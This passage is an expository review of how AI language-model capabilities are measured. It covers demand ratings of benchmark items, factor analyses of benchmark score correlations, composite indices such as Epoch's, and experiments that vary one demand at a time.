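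GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the 16,108 items on 18 scales because having people do it would have cost too much. As a check, five people rated a sample of about 50 items for each scale. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 means identical ratings, 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones, and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83. They then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86.

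That is good agreement, though some of it was easy to achieve. On the scale for modelling minds, both GPT-4o and the people gave more than half of the sampled items a 0, which is weak evidence that they would also agree on whether an item is a 3 or a 4. They disagreed on a question about the results of fertilisation, where the people gave a 0 for knowledge of applied science and GPT-4o gave a 4. The people presumably counted the question as biology, which belongs on the natural-science scale. Rating an item on the wrong scale can have little effect on the estimate of how hard it is, but still misidentify what makes it hard.

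### Specificity and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues then compared the ratings with what each benchmark's creators said it measured, and looked for two properties. A benchmark has specificity if its items require little of any ability other than the one it is meant to measure. It has sensitivity if its items span a wide range of demand levels for that ability.

The Civil Service Examination in AGIEval, a collection of exams written for people, is supposed to measure logical reasoning. According to the ratings, its questions also require considerable amounts of every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's creators designed its Reasoning section to measure only logical and spatial reasoning, but it was also rated as requiring other abilities. Both scores are therefore confounded, though the civil service exam may still predict who will cope with a job that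 needs the same mix of abilities.

TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, lack sensitivity. Their items span a narrow range of demand levels, and TimeQA's are all low, which hides differences between stronger systems. This judgement is a little indirect because none of the 18 scales covers reasoning about time, so it relies on related scales such as logic. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels on many scales, which makes it more sensitive but less specific.

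Across the whole battery, many scales have one cluster of items at level 0 and another around levels 3 and 4. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that most benchmarks do not test a given ability at all, and that the rest concentrate on the levels that separated the leading models at the time. Most items are at level 0 for spatial reasoning and for modelling minds.

### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

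For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated twelve benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue that language models can or cannot reason. The table shows seven of them, ordered roughly by how much reasoning they require.

| Benchmark | Reasoning levels | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Low | Very little |
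| MATH-500 | 2 to 3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 3 to 4 | Length and unfamiliar items |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge, some length |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Mathematical knowledge, length, unfamiliar items |

These differences account for much of the dispute. The optimists often cited items that required little or moderate reasoning, while the pessimists often cited items that required a lot. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard part. Depending on which of these results people looked at, they could have concluded that the model reasons well or hardly at all.

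The ratings explain the size of such drops less well. Between the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, the typical reasoning level rises from around 3 to around 4, but the average rises by less than a full level. On the simple success curve in the previous section, a fall from 61.8% to 13.3% would require a rise of about 2.4 levels. Zhou and colleagues argue that this model's curve is steepest in that range, which may be right. Several demands may also have risen together, since the hard items are somewhat longer and less familiar and require more monitoring of one's own thinking.

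GPQA shows that harder items need not require more reasoning. Its Diamond subset is harder than the full set but requires slightly less reasoning, because the extra difficulty comes mostly from specialist knowledge. GPQA was designed for research on how people might supervise AI systems, which called for questions that a non-expert could not answer with a web search. Zhou and colleagues complain that others, including Anthropic in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since cited GPQA as evidence of reasoning.

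Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported 2025 paper by Shojaee and others. Shojaee's team gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, and found that success collapsed once there were enough discs. They took this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to length, because the puzzles' reasoning ratings stay around 2 to 4 while their volume ratings vary widely. That explanation is plausible, but atypicality, attention and comprehension also vary widely across the puzzles, and the ratings alone cannot show which demand caused a particular failure.

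### From ratings to an ability

Zhou and colleagues estimate one ability of a system by running it on the whole battery and then discarding most of the results. To estimate knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep an item only if natural science is its dominant demand, meaning that no other demand has a higher level. They would keep an item rated 4 for natural science and 3 for logic, but discard one rated 2 for natural science and 5 for applied science, because failing the second item would probably have little to do with natural science.

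In the 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues use Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, as an example. The rule leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items, with 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a logistic curve to these shares, estimating both its position and its slope from the data. Levels with at least 100 items have equal weight in the fit, and levels with fewer items count for less. The system's ability is the demand level at which the curve passes through 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama.

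Llama's accuracy on the same 3,785 items is 62%. Including each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times would make the test harder and lower that accuracy to below 40%. Llama's success rate at level 5 would stay the same, so its curve would not move and its ability would still be 4.3.

This clearly illustrates the difference between performance and ability, but it is a weak test. Copies of an item cannot change the success rate at its level, so the result was certain in advance. A test with different level-5 items would be more demanding, because those items might also need more logic or more reading. Zhou and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence by removing most of the items that had near-duplicates in their demands. This cut the battery to 6,179 items, and the ability estimates barely changed, but the remaining items still came from the same 20 benchmarks.

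Zhou and colleagues define an ability as the area under the curve. For most models this is practically the same as the 50% point, but it prevents negative abilities for very weak models, which fail many items even at the lowest levels. They also assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption probably has little effect on Llama's 4.3, which is within the range of levels that real items cover. But some of the strongest models have estimates well above 5, where the rubrics do not distinguish levels, so those estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

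The method needs only the results of the system being measured. Most statistical methods for estimating abilities compare many systems, so adding a new system can change the estimates for all of them. With this method, Llama's estimate of 4.3 doesn't change when other companies release new systems.

Zhou and colleagues estimated all 18 abilities for 15 models. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and some smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the rest are older. A model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. The reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better at logic and quantities, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. The models rank differently on different abilities, so changing the mix of tasks could change their overall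 ranking.

Applying these profiles to newer systems would be unwise. The battery may also be too easy for them, since o1 already answered 84% of the items correctly.

### Predicting which items a model will get right

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. It uses an item's 18 demand ratings and its rating for guessing to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines the outputs of many decision trees.

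They scored the predictor by AUROC, which is the chance that it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A predictor that assigns the model's average accuracy to every item also gets 0.5, because it ranks no item above another.

Zhou and colleagues used two main baselines. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained further on the text of the questions. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives average AUROCs for these predictors and for two simpler ones from the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models, and the figures for the two main baselines are from the 2025 version.

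| What the predictor uses | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand ratings and the guessing scale | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A single rating of difficulty by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guessing, volume and atypicality only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

When the predictor has trained on other items from the same tasks, the ratings do no better than the Llama baseline. But once the ratings exist, training a predictor for one model takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama baseline. The ratings do better on new benchmarks, where the Llama baseline drops to 0.69 and word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing.

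The predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the Llama baseline. This may matter more in practice than the lead in AUROC, because someone deciding which work to give a model needs to know how likely it is to succeed.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating alone scored 0.70, slightly more than the Llama baseline and only 0.05 less than all the ratings together. Zhou and colleagues describe the full set's lead as large, which seems fair on familiar data, where it is 0.11. On new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful, much of what the ratings contribute appears to be information about an item's general difficulty.

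The predictions were also weaker for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, since a predictor cannot learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails on the battery. They expect better results from a battery that covers more combinations of demands, which is reasonable, but they have not yet tested this.

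### Predicting from the abilities themselves

The predictors in the table never use the ability estimates. They learn directly from ratings and results, so their success supports the ratings more than it supports numbers like Llama's 4.3. Zhou and colleagues tested the abilities with a formula instead. For each of the 18 scales, they subtract the item's demand from the system's ability and convert the difference into a chance of success with the simple logistic curve. They then combine the 18 chances with the chance of a lucky guess:

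S = [(P₁ʳ + P₂ʳ + … + P₁₈ʳ + gʳ)/19]^(1/r)

Here S is the forecast, the P's are the 18 chances, g is the chance of guessing correctly, and r sets how much the lowest values count. With r = 1, S is an ordinary average, which is a compensatory rule. As r falls, the weakest match between ability and demand affects S more. At r = 0, S is the geometric mean, the nineteenth root of the product of the 19 values.

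The average AUROC was 0.74 with r = 1, 0.76 with r = 0.25 and 0.74 with r = 0. Zhou and colleagues prefer 0.25 because it lets a serious shortfall lower the forecast without letting one scale dominate. The differences are too small to settle how abilities combine. It is encouraging that a fixed formula with almost nothing to train sorts items fairly well. But GPT-4o's single rating of overall difficulty got 0.73 on familiar data, so the 18 abilities added only about 0.03. The formula's probabilities were also off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 1 for the trained predictor.

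### A model that rates items for models

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. A sceptic could suspect that it rated items as demanding because it tends to fail such items, in which case using the ratings to explain its failures would be circular.

The method is not strictly circular, because GPT-4o rated the text of each item without using any model's results. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the ratings with other models. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human raters nearly as well as GPT-4o did, at 0.83, and its ratings gave AUROCs of 0.84 on familiar data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, agreed less well, at 0.74, and its ratings gave somewhat worse predictions. On familiar data, GPT-4o remained the easiest model to predict even when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so GPT-4o's predictability does not come from rating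 its own test. The ratings were also stable when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions.

Another of their replies is weaker. They checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from the human raters', and found an average correlation of −0.06 across the 18 scales. But the correlations for single scales run from −0.35 to 0.38, so positive and negative values cancel out in the average. With about 50 items per scale, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.28 or below −0.28, yet five of the 18 scales have one.

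The replies largely settle the worry that GPT-4o was judging its own work, but they do less to rule out errors that language models share. All three model raters learned from large amounts of similar text, so they may have the same mistaken ideas about what a question requires. The only other raters were five people, who saw a small fraction of the items. Good predictions do not remove the doubt, since a rating labeled "logic" could predict failures just by following general difficulty. The most useful scale for prediction was the one for knowing whether one knows the answer, and a rater might give a high value on that scale to any question that looks hard.

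### Scales that overlap

Some of the scales are strongly correlated, which makes the abilities they measure hard to tell apart. The two correlations above 0.8 both involve the scale for learning and abstraction, which also correlates strongly with logical reasoning and with the scales for monitoring one's own thinking.

Zhou and colleagues answer that a correlation of 0.8 still leaves room for items that are high on one scale and low on the other, and that the overlap reflects the benchmarks they used. This defends the idea that the abilities are distinct, but it does not help much with separating them on the present battery, where such items are scarce. Prediction also does not require all 18 scales. A predictor with only six of the 19 ratings had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, within 0.03 of the full set. Prunty and colleagues, who built workplace profiles with similar rubrics, dealt with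 the same overlap by merging scales.

### Thin coverage

There is especially little evidence on social abilities. Modelling minds is the dominant demand on only 343 items, and just 13 of those are at level 5. Zhou and colleagues say that results on this scale need caution and that recent AI conferences produced few good benchmarks of this kind.

One item that both the people and GPT-4o rated 5 for modelling minds can be answered by logic alone. A celebrity is the subject of gossip. If she stays silent, the public will believe it, and if she denies it, the denial will spread it further. Of the four statements offered, the one that must then be true is that she cannot stop the gossip from harming her reputation. That answer follows from the two "if" statements, without any insight into anyone's feelings. If many of the 343 items are like this, the reasoning models' advantage on the social scale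 may be partly an advantage in logic.

On items where spatial reasoning is the dominant demand, Zhou and colleagues found that success did not fall as the spatial rating rose, although it did fall with higher ratings on each of the other 17 scales. They attribute this to the small number of spatial items. Whatever the reason, a spatial ability estimated from these items means little, because the method assumes that success falls as demand rises.

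### What "dominant" leaves in

The rule for selecting items allows ties, so an item rated 4 for natural science still counts as a natural-science item if it is also rated 4 for logic and reading. Zhou and colleagues would prefer pure items, with one demand above zero and all the others at zero, but so few exist that keeping only those would have discarded most of the battery. Testing every combination of levels is also impractical because it would take at least 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion. The researchers present the rule as a practical compromise and concede that the estimates become less reliable as the items become less pure.

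Because of this compromise, the estimate of an ability still depends partly on the test. Suppose half of the level-4 science items also need level-4 logic, and a system solves 40% of those and 80% of the rest. Its success rate at level 4 is 60%. On another battery, 90% of the level-4 science items need level-4 logic, so the same system solves only 44%. Its estimated science ability falls, although it knows just as much science. The estimate is therefore protected against changes in the number of items at each level, as in the example of the repeated items, but not against changes in what else those items demand.

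Better items would reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues propose adding more benchmarks whose items draw on only a few demands, and extending the scales upwards for stronger systems. Raters would first use the present rubrics, then apply a second set, running from 5 to 10+, to items rated 5+. Existing ratings below 5 would keep their meaning, so estimates for older and newer models would stay comparable.

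## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Correlations between benchmark scores can be calculated without reading the items, so unlike demand ratings, they don't depend on how a rater interprets each item. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, systems that do well on one should also do well on the others, however different the questions look.

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out two requirements for evidence of this kind. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns uses two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, to show why both are necessary. If models that do well on one also do well on the other, the two may measure a common ability. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores on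 a history quiz, the correlations give no reason to call that ability mathematical.

### Factors and components

Nineteen tests have 171 pairwise correlations, which is too many to interpret by eye. Factor analysis tries to account for them with a few latent factors, which are unobserved variables that the analyst infers from the correlations. With one factor, the model for each benchmark is:

score = loading × factor + the benchmark's own part

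A benchmark's loading is how closely its scores follow the factor. The benchmark's own part is whatever it shares with no other benchmark, such as the effect of an odd answer format. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and share nothing except the factor, their scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, one factor is enough to reproduce the correlations. If two of them test mathematics and two test history, and the correlations are 0.8 within each subject but only 0.3 between the subjects, the analyst needs two factors.

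Principal component analysis is a similar method. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from system to system, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kearns points out that it has no separate term for variation specific to one benchmark, so that variation ends up in the components.

Both methods report how much of the variance (the differences between systems' scores) each factor or component accounts for. When every pair of four benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the first component necessarily accounts for 85% of the variance. The 85% is another way of stating the correlations and adds no evidence about what causes them.

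The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark would. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data of the same size, and often keeps fewer than Kaiser's rule does. The correlations also don't determine the factors uniquely. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that an analyst can rotate the factors, or replace them with mixtures of one another, without changing how well they fit. The analyst then has to name the factors that result.

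### One factor, three or eight

Kearns reviews the first studies to apply these methods to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, released between June 2021 and January 2023, on tasks from a large collection called HELM. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the shared variance, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The three factors fit the data poorly (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum), which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

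Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. They first grouped the tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and model size explained about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

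Ruan and colleagues (2024) aimed more to forecast performance than to explain it. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and all three for 96.7%. They used the components and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute alone.

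Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models and 44 tasks, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. Two language models helped to name the factors. The one called "precision and fidelity" combines a summarising task with symbolic arithmetic, on the grounds that both call for exactness. That may be right, but scores on two tasks can also correlate because the same developers worked on both, and the name is not evidence of a shared ability. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the correct number. The studies differ in their models, tests and rules for keeping factors, so none of these counts shows how many abilities a language model has.

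### Model size and the general factor

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because the models tested vary widely in size. Suppose a model's reading and arithmetic scores each combine the same effect of size with a part specific to that skill, and these specific parts are independent of size and of each other. In a sample ranging from tiny to huge models, size might contribute a variance of 4 to each score and the specific part a variance of 1, so the scores would correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. In a sample of similar-sized models, size might contribute only 0.25, and the correlation would drop to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The two skills are equally distinct in both samples, but a factor analysis of the first would find a strong general factor.

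Kearns tested how far this happens with real models in a master's thesis at Oxford. He took 4,395 models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. He compared their scores on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking objects as people swap them. Correlations between subtasks averaged 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two subtasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list, and the lowest was 0.11, between one about sports and one about who is lying. That range is some evidence of both convergence and discrimination.

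To control for size, he fitted an S-shaped curve for each subtask that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. He then correlated how far the models' actual scores were above or below these predictions. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Size therefore partly explains why scores rise together, but three-quarters of the average correlation remains after controlling for it. Size was only a moderate predictor, accounting for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask. The number of parameters is also a crude measure of what a developer puts into a model, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. The remaining 0.48 may come partly from such differences and partly from a general ability, and these correlations cannot separate the two. If larger models have more general ability, controlling for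 size also removes some of the correlation due to that ability.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, puts size and capabilities at different stages. Size influences a model's capabilities, and the capabilities, together with error, produce its scores:

capability = weight × log(size) + the model's own part

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + the subtask's own part

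The transformation corrects for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between capability and scores. Without the correction for guessing, it treats a rise from 90% to 95% as nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. Kearns compared five-factor versions of the model with and without the transformation, and with and without size.

| Version | Shares of shared variance for the largest factors |
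|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size (structured capabilities model) | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the raw scores, one factor dominates and is related to model size. Kearns concludes that this general factor is illusory, a proxy for scale, and that including size in the analysis shows this. The table does not support that explanation, because the dominant factor had already split when he transformed the scores, before he included size, and adding size barely changed each factor's share of the variance. Part of the original dominance therefore probably came from analysing percentages as if each point were worth the same.

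Including size does improve the results on two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters, because an AI model's size is informative about its capabilities. The fit gets slightly worse on measures of how closely the statistical model reproduces the observed correlations, though all the versions are acceptable by the usual standards.

The three largest factors in the structured model all rise with the size of the language models, but they start rising at different sizes. The first to rise covers subtasks such as counting objects and reading dates. The second covers logical deduction, sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third is present mainly in the largest models and covers subtasks that require several steps, such as tracking the swapped objects. Kearns interprets these factors as distinct capabilities, but they could also be groups of subtasks with similar difficulty.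 Scores on subtasks that only large models can do will vary together among large models and hardly vary among small ones, and this alone can make those subtasks look like a group.

He then tested prediction by withholding one subtask at a time. He estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18 subtasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of results on the withheld subtask to learn how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gain came from one subtask about the order of events. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin, which is better evidence and suggests that the scores contain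 a good deal of information about models besides their size.

### Benchmarks that share a label

BIG-Bench Hard is one collection in one format, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on all 56 and labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation), and 39 had safety labels such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

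The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median model. They dropped another four because their model rankings differed from published ones, apparently because of format. On one of these, bAbI, the prompt called for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues correlated each pair's rankings of the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well. But reasoning benchmarks agreed about as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so there was convergence without discrimination. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks converged less. Those labelled bias, refusal or safety detection often agreed weakly or not at all with others of the same label.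 This does not necessarily mean they were badly built, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used individual items from 37 of the benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted models' answers first from one shared ability and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. The table gives the average gain in AUROC from using separate abilities. As in the previous section, AUROC measures how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones.

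| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helps less than separating the reasoning benchmarks from one another. Separating refusal from over-refusal helps most. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmless requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. These benchmarks were designed to measure something that refusal benchmarks miss, and the correlations suggest that they do.

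Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Most of this effect came from benchmarks on which a language model marks free-text answers, but nearly all of these in this set are refusal benchmarks, so format and label are confounded. The most informative case is SGBench's refusal test, which is multiple-choice and ranks models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks do than like the free-text refusal tests do. Similarly, the gender and race sections of a bias benchmark agree with each other more than with the gender or race sections of other benchmarks.

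### A bias score that follows reasoning

BBQ is a test of social bias, and often the only bias benchmark in the documentation for commercial models. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be poor at working out what follows from a text.

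Burnell and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated with performance on reasoning tasks. Desai and colleagues then tested this on their own models and found that BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its new model had mainly become better at reading carefully.

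Whether the score measures reasoning in particular is less certain. The other bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another, so it is not unusual for one to correlate more strongly with something else. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not first remove the general dimension on which all capability benchmarks rise together, and BBQ accuracy may reflect that dimension. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more with other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability benchmarks, so the method does not classify every benchmark as a measure of capability.

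Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models guess from personal details whether someone earns over $50,000 and lose points for differences between groups. Its scores correlate more strongly with those on knowledge benchmarks than with those on bias benchmarks, but the correlation is negative, perhaps because models with more knowledge of past inequality produce larger gaps. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlation in the same data.

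### The case for one number

If capability benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, it seems reasonable to combine them into a single number. Unlike any one benchmark, this number lets researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The method applies the logistic success curve to whole benchmarks, with one overall capability for each system and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

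Ho and colleagues estimated all three together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, they can still be compared through models that took some of each one's tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

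The single number reproduces the data fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average in benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Those scores were part of the fit, so predicting other data is a better test. Ho and colleagues used time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a person would need for them. They fitted the conversion from the single number to time horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The single number accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Some individual benchmarks did better, but on far fewer models.

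Other collections give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work. Parallel analysis again kept a single factor. Both studies used data from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

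This is a strong case for using a composite to rank general-purpose systems or to track progress over the years. Averaging over many benchmarks also reduces the effect of any single benchmark that has contaminated items or a faulty answer key. A composite is probably the best single figure available to a buyer who expects varied work and has no test of their own.

Ho and colleagues say that capabilities are "of course" not one number and that they chose one for simplicity. The errors in their predictions also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers were aiming at different things. The composite score averages out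 these differences, although the one on SWE-bench Verified matters to a buyer who wants software repaired.

### A different set of models, a different factor

A factor describes the differences within a particular group of systems, and the group keeps changing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four from the period of reasoning models that began in September 2024. Krakauer takes this decline as a sign that models have begun to specialise.

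The samples are far too small to establish that, as Krakauer partly concedes. With only four models, the first component would typically account for more than half of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Correlations also shrink when the models in a group are close in ability. When Krakauer pooled 22 models from all periods, the first component accounted for 93% of the variance, and removing the trend over time reduced that to 81%. The same benchmarks can therefore suggest one dominant ability or a less clear pattern, depending on which models the analyst includes.

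Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates in place of size. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the factor therefore reflects how recent a model is, but this does not make it an artefact because, as Zhu notes, the trend over time includes real progress.

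The composite also depends on its sample. Epoch AI estimates the values for systems and benchmarks together, so new results can shift earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues designed their demand-based estimates to avoid this.

### One factor without one ability

Even a factor that stayed the same in every sample would not show that a single ability produces each model's scores. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better stereos, so a factor analysis of cars would find a general quality factor, even though brakes and stereos work by separate mechanisms. Krakauer draws the same distinction from psychology, where the general factor of intelligence can be a summary of correlations or a cause of performance, and the evidence is much stronger for the summary than for the cause.

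The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 how a general factor could arise without a general ability. If tests each draw at random on 60 of 100 small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share about 36 skills. If the skills contribute equally, the two tests' scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Every test will correlate with every other, and factor analysis will produce a general factor, although nothing in the test-takers corresponds to it. According to a later theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as they develop. An analyst with only the correlations could not tell whether they came from one of these processes or from a single common ability.

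Language models' scores can also correlate because of joint training. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text and, as Krakauer notes, improve them with known benchmarks in mind. A developer may add more mathematics, code and legal text to the training of a new model at the same time. Scores in all three will then rise together across releases, even if learning one does nothing for the others. Studies of released models alone cannot rule this out, because developers rarely release a model with extra training in just one of these subjects.

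Forecasts depend on why the scores correlate. If a single ability produces the correlation, a model with a higher composite score should also do better on tasks that no benchmark covers. If joint training produces it, the model should do better only on tasks that developers trained for, and the composite would overrate a model from a developer that concentrated on a few benchmarks. This may already be happening on a small scale with the software and image tests.

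Zhu tested whether several factors predict benchmark scores better than one. Using the 96 model configurations with results for all twelve benchmarks, Zhu withheld one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven with either one factor or three. With linear methods, three factors predicted better, although parallel analysis had kept only one. They reduced squared error by 0.037, or about 4% of the variance in the scores. Predictions of the other eight benchmarks also improved, so the additional information was not specific to paid work. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three. Some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different effort settings, which may make the result look more certain than it is. The eleven predictors also always included the other three work-related benchmarks. Zhu says that withholding all four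 at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

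## Experiments that change one demand and hold the rest fixed

Released models differ in size, training text and much else, so a correlation across models usually has several possible explanations. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the model and changing the test. The system in the earlier example scores 57% on arithmetic problems inside long passages, so the experimenter would give it the same sums without the passages. The model and the sums are the same in both runs, so neither can explain a rise in the score.

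Removing the passages may change more than the reading, though, because it also makes the items shorter and perhaps more like exercises from the model's training. To help check whether the reading lowers scores, researchers can add a control task that makes the extra demand without requiring the ability under test. Here, that would be a question about the same passages that needs no arithmetic, such as who paid for the apples. A system that struggles with the reading should do badly on these questions too.

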